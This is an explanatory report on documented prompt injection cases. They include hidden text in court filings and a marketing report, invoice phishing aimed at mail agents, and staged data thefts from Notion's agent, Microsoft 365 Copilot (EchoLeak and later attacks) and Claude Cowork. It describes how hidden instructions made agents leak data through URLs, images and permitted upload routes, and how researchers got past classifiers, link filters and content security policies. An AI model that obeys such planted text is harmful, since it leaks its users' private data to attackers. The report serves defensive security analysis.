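In the first known American case, Matthew Elliott was suing New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court without a lawyer. A clerk had refused to enter a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond properly. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a new motion with tiny white text under the heading and again at the end. He used it to instruct any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the document and work towards overturning the clerk's refusal, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

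According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader found this instruction after noticing odd stretches of white space in the printed file and looking closer. A second filing from the same day contained a shorter version. The court warned Elliott in writing on 31 July and called a hearing. He continued to hide text in his filings, but the later text consisted of jokes and a link to a video.

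At the hearing, Elliott described himself as a "dutiful citizen" who was auditing the court's AI. Spader did not believe him. The hidden instructions called for a favourable result, which counts against his excuse, as it does against the Waseda professor's defence of the preprints.

Spader found no American decision on the subject and drew on the one from Parauapebas. His sanction, issued on 6 August, was milder. Elliott may continue the case but can no longer file electronically. He must bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, which has no text layer where instructions could be hidden.

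Again, no AI system is known to have followed the hidden instructions. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, states that the court does not use AI. Harris Beach Murtha points out that the company's lawyers might have put the motion through a chatbot, but nobody has reported that they did. The attempt might have had a better chance in another court. Techdirt notes that American courts are adopting AI tools to summarise filings, and that when lawyers tested hidden text on several models, some quickly exposed it and others did not.

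### A report that promoted its publisher

The writer of the hidden text was easy to identify in the court cases, but is uncertain in a report on tokenised bank deposits (deposits recorded as digital tokens on a shared ledger). RWA.io, a tokenised-asset company, published the report, and by April 2026 readers had found transparent text on its cover and on page 9. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes two notes to AI summarisers, with instructions to write a summary that credited RWA.io's data and recommended its platform as the leading one.

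Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at a South Korean institute for payments and clearing, found the hidden notes when he converted the PDF to text for a research database. RWA.io's chief executive told Turrin that the company had not known about the notes, accepted that it was accountable, and was trying to trace their source. Turrin suspects they came from an outside editor or marketing agency, which is plausible but unproven, and readers can't check it from the PDF.

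This is the only one of the cases in which an AI system may have followed the hidden instructions. Turrin uploaded the PDF to four assistants and asked each for the recommended solution or leading source in the field. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io. Gemini named a different platform. Claude named RWA.io too, but warned that the PDF contained hidden instructions to promote it. Turrin concludes that the text misled two of the four.

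The test can't support that conclusion. Turrin chose the question to match the hidden text, and an assistant that had read only the visible pages of RWA.io's own report might well have given the same answer. Turrin did not try the question on a copy without the notes, which would have shown whether they changed the answer. Claude's warning does prove that the hidden text reached at least one model. The notes might also have slanted an ordinary summary, but Turrin did not test that.

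### Fraudulent invoices

Criminals have begun to add planted instructions to invoice fraud, which is much older than AI assistants. On 26 October 2026 the email security firm Sublime Security published a report on a campaign it had observed four days earlier. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the emails, which contained invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company, and messages in the name of the target firm's founder or chief executive. Most went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. A faked chain of earlier replies made the request look familiar, and a 10% discount about to expire pressured the recipient to pay quickly.

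The emails also contained instructions, in text that mail programs do not display, for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message, with its PDF unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the same company. If an agent did so, the people who make payments would receive the invoice from the controller's own mailbox, as though the controller had passed it on.

This attack doesn't need all three of Willison's conditions, because it doesn't steal data. The agent only has to read untrusted mail and have permission to forward it. The message also stays inside the company, so a check on what the agent sends to outsiders would miss it. But someone in accounts, or an automatic payment process, still has to approve the transfer before the invoice is paid.

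Sublime tried the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in their summary of the email without following it, and some identified it as an attack and advised the user to report the message. Trent reports no agent forwarding the invoice, in these tests or in a real mailbox, and mentions no company that paid.

The security firm Barracuda published similar findings on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that carried a password-protected attachment and seemed to come from the recipient's own public-sector email address. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden text was meant to make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

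Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a false priority task, a change to a supplier's payment details. An employee who acted on the summary would send money to the attacker. The attack requires only an assistant that writes summaries and a person who trusts them, not an agent with tools. Barracuda did not say how widespread the main campaign it described was, and Mascellino's report describes what the instructions could do but does not name an assistant that followed them.

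### How common and how harmful

Some in the security industry say these attacks became a practical threat in 2026. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, cites reports that Google and the security firm Forcepoint published in April. According to Freestone, the reports show attackers stealing data and credentials by using indirect injection against AI systems in commercial use. But the article names no victims and gives no figures for losses. Its most detailed example is a flaw in the data-monitoring product Grafana, which researchers found and the company fixed. The article recommends controls on access to data as the remedy, and Freestone is chief strategy officer of Kiteworks, which sells such controls.

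Other vendors are more cautious. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), published within days of Freestone's article, counts only a handful of confirmed victims so far. This low count is more credible because Darktrace sells email security and would benefit from a higher one.

Most of the injections that email firms see target AI security tools rather than users' assistants. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the attacks Sublime had seen in real use tried to make such a tool rate an email as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example from September 2025, a false Booking.com invoice with hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign. If the attack succeeds, the victim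 gets an ordinary phishing email that the filter should have stopped. This is harmful, but it doesn't change the assistant's goal or make it send data to anyone.

Much of the hidden text in email contains no instructions. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* argues that most of what security teams find is scanner evasion, which spammers practised long before language models existed. Sublime gives the example of an attacker who pasted in text from a harmless newsletter so that a filter would judge the whole message by it. Microsoft (2026) searched email for the kind of invisible characters used in the October invoices. The first version of the search flagged the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain those characters. After refining the search, Microsoft found a surge of finance-themed phishing in February 2026, but the senders were using the characters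 to get past filters, not to instruct an AI.

The number of emails with hidden text is therefore a poor measure of how many instructions have been planted, and an even worse measure of how many have worked. Wescott, a researcher, told IT Brew about a few dozen distinct phishing emails with hidden text in a single week, and added, "We did not see it work".

The best measurement of how often people hide text for software comes from job applications. Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026) reports on a study for the USENIX Security conference that examined 196,682 real CVs, with names removed, and found hidden injections in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. The researchers regard that as a conservative minimum. More than 90% of those injections were skills, work experience and other keywords missing from the visible CV, rather than direct commands to change the applicant's assessment.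 On these figures, at most about one CV in a thousand held an outright instruction to a model, although the share was growing in newer documents. The study does not show how many applicants got an interview because of the hidden text.

The cases leave little doubt that people now plant instructions in real documents, and that some of these people are criminals. There is still no evidence of large losses, but that doesn't prove that harm is rare. An email security firm sees a message arrive but usually can't see what an assistant does with it afterwards. A slanted summary leaves even less evidence. Turrin, for example, had already written about the bank deposits report before Kim pointed out the hidden text.

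## A PDF that made Notion's agent send out client data

In September 2025, Abi Raghuram of the security firm CodeIntegrity staged an attack on Notion, an app in which companies keep documents and databases. When the user in the demonstration asked Notion's AI agent to summarise a PDF, the agent also looked up a list of the company's clients and put it into a request to an outside server. Researchers who stage an attack can see more of it than an email security firm can, because they control the document, the account and the server that receives the data.

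### What Notion 3.0 added

Notion began offering AI features in 2023, at first for basic jobs such as translating, summarising and transcribing meetings, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 September 2025 it released version 3.0, which turned the assistant into an agent. Co-founder Akshay Kothari wrote in *Introducing Notion 3.0* that the older assistant was good for quick answers and editing a single page, whereas the agent could work by itself for up to 20 minutes across hundreds of pages.

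Notion (2025) said in its release notes that the agent could draw on the company's workspace, connected tools such as Slack, Google Drive and GitHub, and the web. It could use them only within the permissions of the person it was working for. This limit stops an employee from using the agent to read a colleague's private pages, but it does not protect against instructions hidden in a document the employee uploads, because an agent that follows them still has the employee's access to the company's files.

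### From a summary request to a web search

Raghuram's PDF looked like a report on customer feedback. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), the user only uploaded the file and asked the agent to summarise it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Notion had advertised at launch. It received the PDF's invisible text along with the visible text and followed the instructions in the invisible part. It read a client list in the workspace, took each client's name and annual recurring revenue (the yearly income from its subscription), and put them in a web address on a domain that stood in for an attacker's. The agent then gave the address to its web search tool.

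In *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, Willison explains that the tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms. Opening an address sends a request to the server named in it, and servers usually log the requests they receive. Whoever runs the server can then read any data in the address from the log. The server doesn't have to send anything useful back, and a web search looks like a normal part of an agent's work.

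The hidden text had to make the transfer look like part of the job, and The Decoder describes it as resembling an internal work instruction. It presented the transfer as important company business, described the outside server as one of the company's own systems, and claimed that the step was already approved. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage, one reader compared the wording to a phishing email because both used a claim of authority, false urgency, convincing technical detail and a show of security.

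The model could not check any of these claims from the text it had received. An employee who got the same message could have asked a colleague whether the system existed. The text also needed no jailbreak, because companies often move client lists between their own systems.

Some readers wondered how a stranger's file would get into a company's Notion workspace. Willison replied in the frontpage discussion that an attacker could email a PDF with a title that made the recipient want to share it with colleagues. Another reader pointed out that many companies automatically upload invoices and other documents to Notion. In that case no employee decides to trust the file, though someone still has to ask the agent a question that leads it to the file.

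### Why access controls did not help

Notion 3.0 met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: the workspace held private data, the PDF was untrusted content, and the search tool could send data out. CodeIntegrity's write-up gave a different list, which The Decoder repeated: language-model agents, tool access and long-term memory. But the attack took place within a single request and did not use the agent's memory, so a company could have blocked it by disabling web access but not by disabling memory.

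Each part of the product did what its makers intended. The software extracted the PDF's text, the permission system let the agent open a list its user could open, and the search tool accepted an address. One reader on frontpage argued that Notion should hold its AI to the same access limits as its users. Another replied that Notion meant both the user and the agent to see the revenue figures. Unlike the agent, a person would not send them to an unknown address just because text in a stranger's PDF described the task as important.

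Developers usually fix a security bug by making the program behave as they intended. Notion could not do that, so it had to take an ability away from the agent or add a new check. Schneier wrote that everyone was rushing to deploy such systems without considering the risks, and did not single out Notion.

Willison suggested stopping the search tool from accepting web addresses as a short-term fix. This would have blocked the route used in the demonstration, but Notion's agent could also connect to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Jira, any of which might open another. Willison objected that Notion left users to decide whether to connect these services, when they were unlikely to understand the danger.

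### Doubts about whether the data arrived

Some readers doubted that the attack had worked from start to finish. One reader on frontpage tried to reproduce it and concluded that Notion searched for the address without contacting the server. If so, the client data would have reached a search provider but not the attacker. Another noted that CodeIntegrity had not shown server logs containing the stolen data.

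In a different test, Willison then asked Notion's AI to make a page from the contents of a web address and found Notion's visit in the server's logs. This showed that Notion's AI could contact an outside server. But the request came openly from the user, and the AI may have handled it with a different function from the one in Raghuram's demonstration. There is good public evidence that the agent obeyed the PDF and composed the request, but weaker evidence that the data reached its destination. Notion's reply, as The Decoder reports it, did not dispute the finding.

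It is also unclear how reliable the attack was, because the public accounts mention one model and don't give the number of attempts. The hidden text might have worked nearly every time or only occasionally. Raghuram staged the theft to make a point about a new product, and CodeIntegrity sells software that controls what agents can do. Both are reasons to want a success rate, though the commercial interest doesn't make the weakness less real.

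### Notion's first fixes

Notion had responded by 22 September, four days after the release. A spokesperson told The Decoder that the company had improved its detection of planted instructions, including those in attached files, and that a security team regularly attacked the product to find weaknesses. Notion also began requiring users to approve suspicious-looking or model-generated links before an agent opened them. Administrators could set rules for links across a company or switch off agents' web access.

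Better detection helps only if the detector recognises the planted instruction. Link approval applies to the outgoing request, so it can stop a theft even when the detector has missed the instruction and the model has followed it. Notion's announced measures did not include Willison's proposal to remove web addresses from the search tool, which would have taken a convenient function away from users. The company instead relied on the user to refuse a bad request, which works only if the agent holds the request until the user answers.

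### A confirmation that came too late

In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor described in *Notion AI* a case in which a user uploads a job applicant's CV as a PDF and asks Notion's AI to help update a hiring tracker, the page where a company keeps notes on its candidates. The CV contains an instruction that a person cannot see. The AI follows it without waiting for the user's approval and adds an image to the tracker whose web address contains the tracker's text.

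The outward channel this time was the image. A web page usually stores only an image's address, and the browser fetches the picture when it displays the page. Events took place in this order:

1. The AI wrote the image into the hiring tracker.
2. Notion saved the edit, and the user's browser requested the image from the attacker's server.
3. Notion asked whether the user trusted the outside site.

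The attacker had the data by the third step. The user could still reject the edit, which would remove the image from the tracker, but the request had already sent the data. PromptArmor's server logs contained salary expectations, feedback on candidates, details of internal roles and diversity hiring goals, all from a tracker set up for the test. These logs are stronger evidence that the data arrived than CodeIntegrity's demonstration, although neither PromptArmor nor CodeIntegrity reported a success rate.

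A confirmation step protects data only if it comes before the first action that the user cannot undo, and developers can easily misjudge which action that is. Most page edits are reversible because a user can restore the earlier version. But if an edit adds an outside image, the browser sends a request as soon as it displays the image, so even a preview shown for approval could leak data. Notion's warning displayed the image's address, which contained text from the tracker, so a careful user could have noticed that something was wrong but still have been too late to prevent the leak.

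The controls Notion had introduced in September did not cover this route well. Switching off the agent's web access would not have blocked the image, because the user's browser requested it. Notion also used a language model to scan uploaded documents and warn about malicious ones, but PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing this scanner, so the demonstration does not test it. PromptArmor argued that planted text could cause the scanning model to classify a malicious file as safe, and that an attacker could instead use a web page or a Notion page, which Notion did not appear to scan.

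Unlike the September attack, this one relied on an ordinary software bug. Notion meant to ask before allowing contact with an outside site, but its software saved the edit first. PromptArmor recommended that Notion stop loading outside images in AI-written pages without the user's explicit approval. It also recommended a content security policy, a list of approved domains that the browser enforces for a page. The policy would work even if the approval step failed again, as long as no approved server could forward the request elsewhere. PromptArmor therefore advised Notion to check the server that delivers its images for this weakness.

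The same kind of image could leak data from Notion Mail, the company's email app. If a user asked its drafting assistant to write an email based on one trusted and one untrusted page, text in the untrusted page could make the assistant send out content from the trusted one. Less data was at risk because the assistant seemed able to read only the pages the user named. PromptArmor records a January fix for AI edits to documents but lists none for email drafts.

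### Two weeks from report to fix

PromptArmor reported the problem on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws for other firms. Five days later it learned that the report had been rejected as "Not Applicable". The rejection seems inconsistent with the rules Notion had published on HackerOne, which required reports of prompt injection to demonstrate a security impact, such as data leaving the workspace. On 16 December Notion had also added that invisible characters used to alter the AI's answers were in scope if they had such an impact.

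PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January. Notion contacted the firm the same day, explained that HackerOne's staff had assessed the report before Notion's own team saw it, and deployed a fix that night. Most of the delay therefore came from assessing the report rather than fixing the product. A report of a planted instruction can look like a complaint about a model's bad answer, which Notion's rules excluded, unless the assessor traces where the data goes.

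### Approval for agents that run unattended

In early 2026, Notion released Custom Agents, which teams can set to run on a schedule or in response to an event. This made the timing of approval more important, because nobody may be watching when such an agent opens a document. According to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, an agent now notifies the user and waits for approval if it generates a web address that wasn't in the user's original prompt.

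This rule checks where an address came from, so it is better suited to planted instructions than a check for suspicious links. An attacker can choose a respectable-looking domain but cannot add it to the user's prompt. The rule would have caught the address in CodeIntegrity's PDF. However, it applies only to links that the agent itself opens, so Notion still has to control images that a browser loads. OpenAI describes a similarly narrow safeguard for its own agents, meant to prevent them from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address. OpenAI cautions that the safeguard does not guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions.

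An agent doing web research may also ask the user to approve many new addresses, and a user who has approved dozens of harmless ones may stop reading them. Adversa AI's *Notion AI Agent Security Risks* notes that users can permanently exempt a connected tool from confirmation, and recommends that companies turn this option off for tools that can change data. Adversa AI, a security vendor, also found no published independent tests of Notion's defences against planted instructions.

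Custom Agents have their own permissions, so someone may be able to use an agent to get information they could not open directly. An instruction planted in that person's document could then make the agent retrieve the same information. Notion recommends giving each agent access only to the pages it needs.

Notion advises customers who work with documents from outsiders to choose larger models, which it considers better at recognising malicious instructions. This may lower the risk, but Claude Sonnet 4, which Notion had presented as one of the best models available, obeyed Raghuram's PDF. Notion compares its protections to email filters that catch most phishing and acknowledges that no system stops every attack.

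No Notion customer is publicly known to have lost data through either attack. Notion offers logs of its agents' actions, which could help a company check whether the search tool has been used to steal data. In November 2026 Notion disclosed that intruders in the systems of one of its suppliers, Fireworks AI, may have obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI from fewer than 1% of workspaces. The transcripts had no labels identifying the user or company. Unlike the two attacks, this breach didn't require deceiving an assistant.

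## EchoLeak: data taken from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click

On 11 June 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. An outsider could take private data from a company by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to open the message, show it to Copilot or click on anything. Both attacks on Notion, the first of which came three months later, needed a user to give the assistant a stranger's document.

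EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a second score of 7.5, one grade lower. Even the lower score is for an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim.

### How an unread email reached the model

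Before it answers a question, Copilot gathers material from the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to the lab's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). If an employee asks how a planned merger is going, Copilot retrieves matching passages from everything that employee is allowed to read. If a stranger's email also matches, its text goes into the model's input next to the merger papers.

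In Aim Labs' demonstration, the model followed instructions in an attacker's email and put the most sensitive information in its input into the web address of an image. The user's browser requested the image as soon as Copilot's answer appeared, sending the information out with it. PromptArmor later found that Notion could leak data through the same kind of request.

Although the attack was "zero-click", it worked only if the employee used Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which suggests that the theft could happen while the employee was away. But by Ravia's account, nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and the retrieval step selected the email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing an email that matched questions on various office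 topics, but Ravia does not report how often Copilot retrieved it. As with the Notion attacks, there is no public success rate.

The data an attacker could steal was also limited to what was in the model's input: the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the company. In a new conversation, a question about a merger would have exposed the merger papers Copilot fetched to answer it, but a question about the canteen menu would probably have exposed little.

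### Who may read a file and who wrote it

Copilot's permissions cover what an employee may read, so any email in the employee's mailbox passes the check, regardless of who sent it. That check was enough before AI assistants, because an email in one folder had no effect on a confidential file in another. Retrieval puts both into a single sequence of tokens, where the model may treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction for handling the company's file.

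Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The model is again David C's confused deputy. Ravia wants a narrower name than prompt injection because a precise description of a flaw can lead to a precise defence. For example, once engineers had singled out the stack overflow as one kind of memory error, they could build a protection against it. A defence against scope violations would check whether untrusted text is directing the model to use trusted data, so it would not depend on spotting suspicious wording. Aim Security developed a product on this principle, but Ravia gives no test results for it.

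Adir Gruss, the firm's co-founder, told Goldman that the "basic design flaw" is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data together. He expects a lasting fix to require either models that better separate instructions from data or mandatory controls in the applications around them.

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI product. Willison (2025) saw it as less novel, describing it as an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Willison is right about how the data was sent out, since attackers had hidden data in web addresses before, but the malicious instructions reached Copilot in a newer way. Ravia points out that in earlier demonstrations the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content, or the attacker could take only very restricted data. Warning staff about uploading strangers' files does not protect a company against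 an email that Copilot fetches by itself.

### Three protections in a row

Microsoft had foreseen attacks like this and had put three protections in place. A classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions, examined text before it reached the model. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. A content security policy limited the sites from which the browser could load images. Aim Labs got past all three. It also kept Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect the email.

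Copilot's layers of protection were weaker together than a simple calculation would suggest, because an attacker can work on the first filter until something passes, keep what worked and move on to the second. If three filters each stopped nine attacks in ten and failed independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through, but that calculation suits random faults rather than an attacker who adapts. Gruss told Goldman that the team spent about three months taking Copilot apart. It could reliably get through the whole series once it had found a reliable way through each protection.

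The layers did make the attack harder. After Aim Labs' researchers got past the classifier and the link filter, the victim still had to click a link. The browser rule blocked their first attempt to remove the need for a click. Their first way around that rule required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar website. Up to that point the attack, like ordinary phishing, depended on the victim doing something. The next workaround needed no action from the victim.

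The classifier's task was the hardest of the three, because work emails are full of legitimate instructions. Ravia adds that good collections of real planted instructions are scarce, while the possible topics, tones and languages are nearly endless. *CrackedPDFs* tests detectors on the same problem in PDFs. The other two protections dealt with links and image addresses. The actual fault was that none of the three checked whether an outsider's email had influenced what Copilot did with an internal file.

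### Report and repair

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* confirms that Microsoft completed the repair that month. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs held back its findings until the repair was complete and published them in June, on the same day as Microsoft's advisory.

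Gruss called the time Microsoft took "on the (very) high side" and blamed it partly on how new the problem was. Aim Labs had to help the right teams at Microsoft understand it. At Notion, by contrast, the fix itself had taken less than a day.

Microsoft told Goldman that no customers had been affected, and Aim Labs knew of none either. This is plausible, because the researchers kept the method private until Microsoft had fixed the flaw. But Microsoft did not explain how it had checked in the statement Goldman quotes, and an attack would have left the victim few signs. Ravia also notes that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack, so organisations using Copilot were probably exposed until the fix.

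### Defences proposed after EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, describes the incident as the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial service. That wording is too strong, since the only known theft was a demonstration. The study is more useful for its list of defences for each stage of the attack. The table gives the study's expectations for the last stage, in which data leaves without a click.

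| Measure | What it does | Expected to stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | marks outside text as having no authority | no |
| Provenance gating | uses internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | no |
| Output policy gate | allows only approved formats in answers | no |
| Egress monitoring | looks for personal data and web addresses on the way out | no |
| Address allowlist | permits links only to approved domains | yes |
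| Strict content security policy | limits the sites the browser may contact | yes |
| Signed media proxy | fetches images only from signed addresses that expire | yes |
| Human approval | has a person approve the use of outside content | yes |

These are predictions. One passage of the study refers to tests, but Reddy and Gujral say elsewhere that they worked from public accounts and ran no experiments. The division is still reasonable, because three of the four measures marked "yes" restrict where a request can go, which doesn't depend on how the model reads an email. However, a rule of that kind was already in place, and Aim Labs found a gap in it. A "strict" rule would therefore need every service on the approved list to be safe, and the study does not show how a company as large as Microsoft could be sure of that.

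Provenance gating comes closest to fixing the underlying flaw. Reddy and Gujral write that if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak would fail "by design", but their table marks the measure as failing. Both may be right, depending on what the user asks. Copilot doesn't need a stranger's email to answer a question about a merger, but an employee who asks for a summary of the week's mail is requesting outside text, which will be in the input alongside confidential messages from colleagues.

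The study suggests a stricter rule for such cases, under which an assistant may summarise an outside item but may not combine it with internal material unless someone authorises it. This would protect the merger papers but make the assistant less useful, since a purchasing manager could no longer ask whether a supplier's offer fits the department's budget without that authorisation. Marking outside text so that the model gives it less weight would restrict the assistant less, but it works only if the model follows the marking. Research designs such as CaMeL enforce such labels in ordinary code.

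### Later attacks on Copilot

Since EchoLeak, researchers have also attacked Copilot through office files. In 2025 Adam Logue showed that a request to summarise a spreadsheet could lead to the theft of recent emails, according to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. That attack still needed a click. The security firm Rubrik presented a more serious attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how a user who asks about a document unknowingly gives an outsider a live connection to the conversation. The outsider can send Copilot instructions, read the replies and decide what to request next, whereas an EchoLeak email had to contain the whole plan in advance. Greshake and colleagues had shown this kind of remote control in 2023, but on a mock assistant.

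With ChatMate, Rubrik also found a way out of the sandbox where Copilot runs the code it writes, a closed environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. EchoLeak had not tested this protection. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026), the researchers reached Microsoft's underlying cloud systems and potentially a customer's stored files, whereas EchoLeak could take only what was in the model's input. The Information's *New Microsoft Copilot Security Flaws Show How AI Can Leak Customer Secrets* reports that Rubrik told Microsoft about the flaw in April and Microsoft fixed it soon afterwards. Rubrik believes the attack would not have looked suspicious in a customer's logs. Microsoft pointed to its logging product but did not immediately say whether it covers the sandbox. If it doesn't, a customer would struggle to find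 out whether anyone had used the flaw.

Another researcher, Håkon Måløy, used a Word file to corrupt documents rather than steal from them. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that hidden text in the file makes Copilot alter a report and copy the same text into the finished version, from which it can spread to the next document. The attack needs no channel for sending data out, because employees send the altered files to one another as part of their work. Måløy told Microsoft in March 2026. McCann (2026) reports in *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs* that Microsoft's partial fixes had not stopped this class of attack by late July.

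Some Copilot flaws of the period used malicious links instead of documents, and a company can at least warn its staff about strange links. CoSnitch, which the security firm Varonis disclosed in August 2026, began with a malicious web address, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. SearchLeak, another Varonis finding, began the same way, and The Next Web describes it as requiring a single click.

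On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, presented three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). As in EchoLeak, the attacker's email sits unread in the mailbox until an ordinary request brings it into the model's input. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed these routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. ReLeak was a research demonstration, and Cato knows of no victims, although Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls it a campaign by hackers.

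Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato's researchers believe "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems and has an interest in saying so, but its findings support the complaint. In May 2025, Microsoft closed the route that EchoLeak used, but more than a year later Copilot could still retrieve a stranger's email alongside a company's private messages and follow the instructions in it.

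## Claude Cowork and Atlassian Rovo: data leaving through permitted routes

In mid-January 2026, PromptArmor showed that a document could make Anthropic's Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account. In August it published a similar attack on Rovo, the assistant made by the software company Atlassian. Both products had a control that an administrator might have expected to stop the data from leaving. Cowork's code could contact only a short list of internet addresses, and the organisation in the Rovo test had switched off web search. But Cowork sent the data to an address on its list, and Rovo used a tool that the web search setting did not govern.

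### An address Cowork needed

Anthropic first released Cowork, an agent for office work, as a research preview. The user connects a folder, and the agent can read and change the files in it. At launch, any code the agent wrote ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. The virtual machine blocked traffic to almost every internet address.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Cowork's release. In the demonstration, the user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploaded a Word document posing as a "skill", a file of instructions for Claude on how to do a certain kind of work, and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the property files. The document contained hidden instructions to upload the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account,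 which Cowork did without asking for approval. The attacker could then question Claude about the stolen loan estimate, which contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

The virtual machine let the upload through because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork has to contact to work. But those servers also store files for every other Anthropic customer. The network check covered where the request was going, but not whose account would receive the file.

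PromptArmor notes that an ordinary document, a web page or a connected service could have carried the same text as the skill.

This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also tested Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better, in a scenario where a developer uploaded a malicious technical guide, and it sent out customer records by the same route. PromptArmor does not say how many attempts either test took, so the Opus result shows that a stronger model could be deceived but not how often.

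### Seven months from first report to fix

Anthropic already knew about the gap. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat app in October 2025 and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. In his attack, the user only asked Claude to summarise a document, but planted text made Claude save the user's last conversation as a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, far more than fits in a web address. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused to follow the planted text for a long time, until Rehberger found a version that worked reliably.

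Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October through HackerOne, which also handled Notion's reports. An hour later the report was closed as out of scope, on the grounds that it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that data theft of this kind was in scope and blamed the closure on a fault in its process. As a simple fix, Rehberger had proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

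Cowork launched in January without that repair. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic then confirmed plans to update the virtual machine. The fix closely follows Rehberger's proposal. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a program inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session's own credential. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork is indistinguishable from any other customer's once it reaches Anthropic's servers. Anthropic gives no date for the fix, but it was in place by 25 May 2026, seven months after Rehberger's report.

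Anthropic concedes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It had thought of the allowed list as a filter on destinations, but now calls each entry a "capability grant", because permission to contact an address includes the use of every function available there. The Cowork evidence is unusually strong because the vendor has confirmed both the flaw and its cause, though PromptArmor reported a demonstration rather than a theft from a real customer.

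### Asking users to judge files

Anthropic's first answer had left much of the protection to users, advising them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to spot suspicious actions. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace made a similar point to Apostol, saying that people with technical skill know how to isolate an agent or avoid a risky connection, but that most of the people Cowork is meant for do not.

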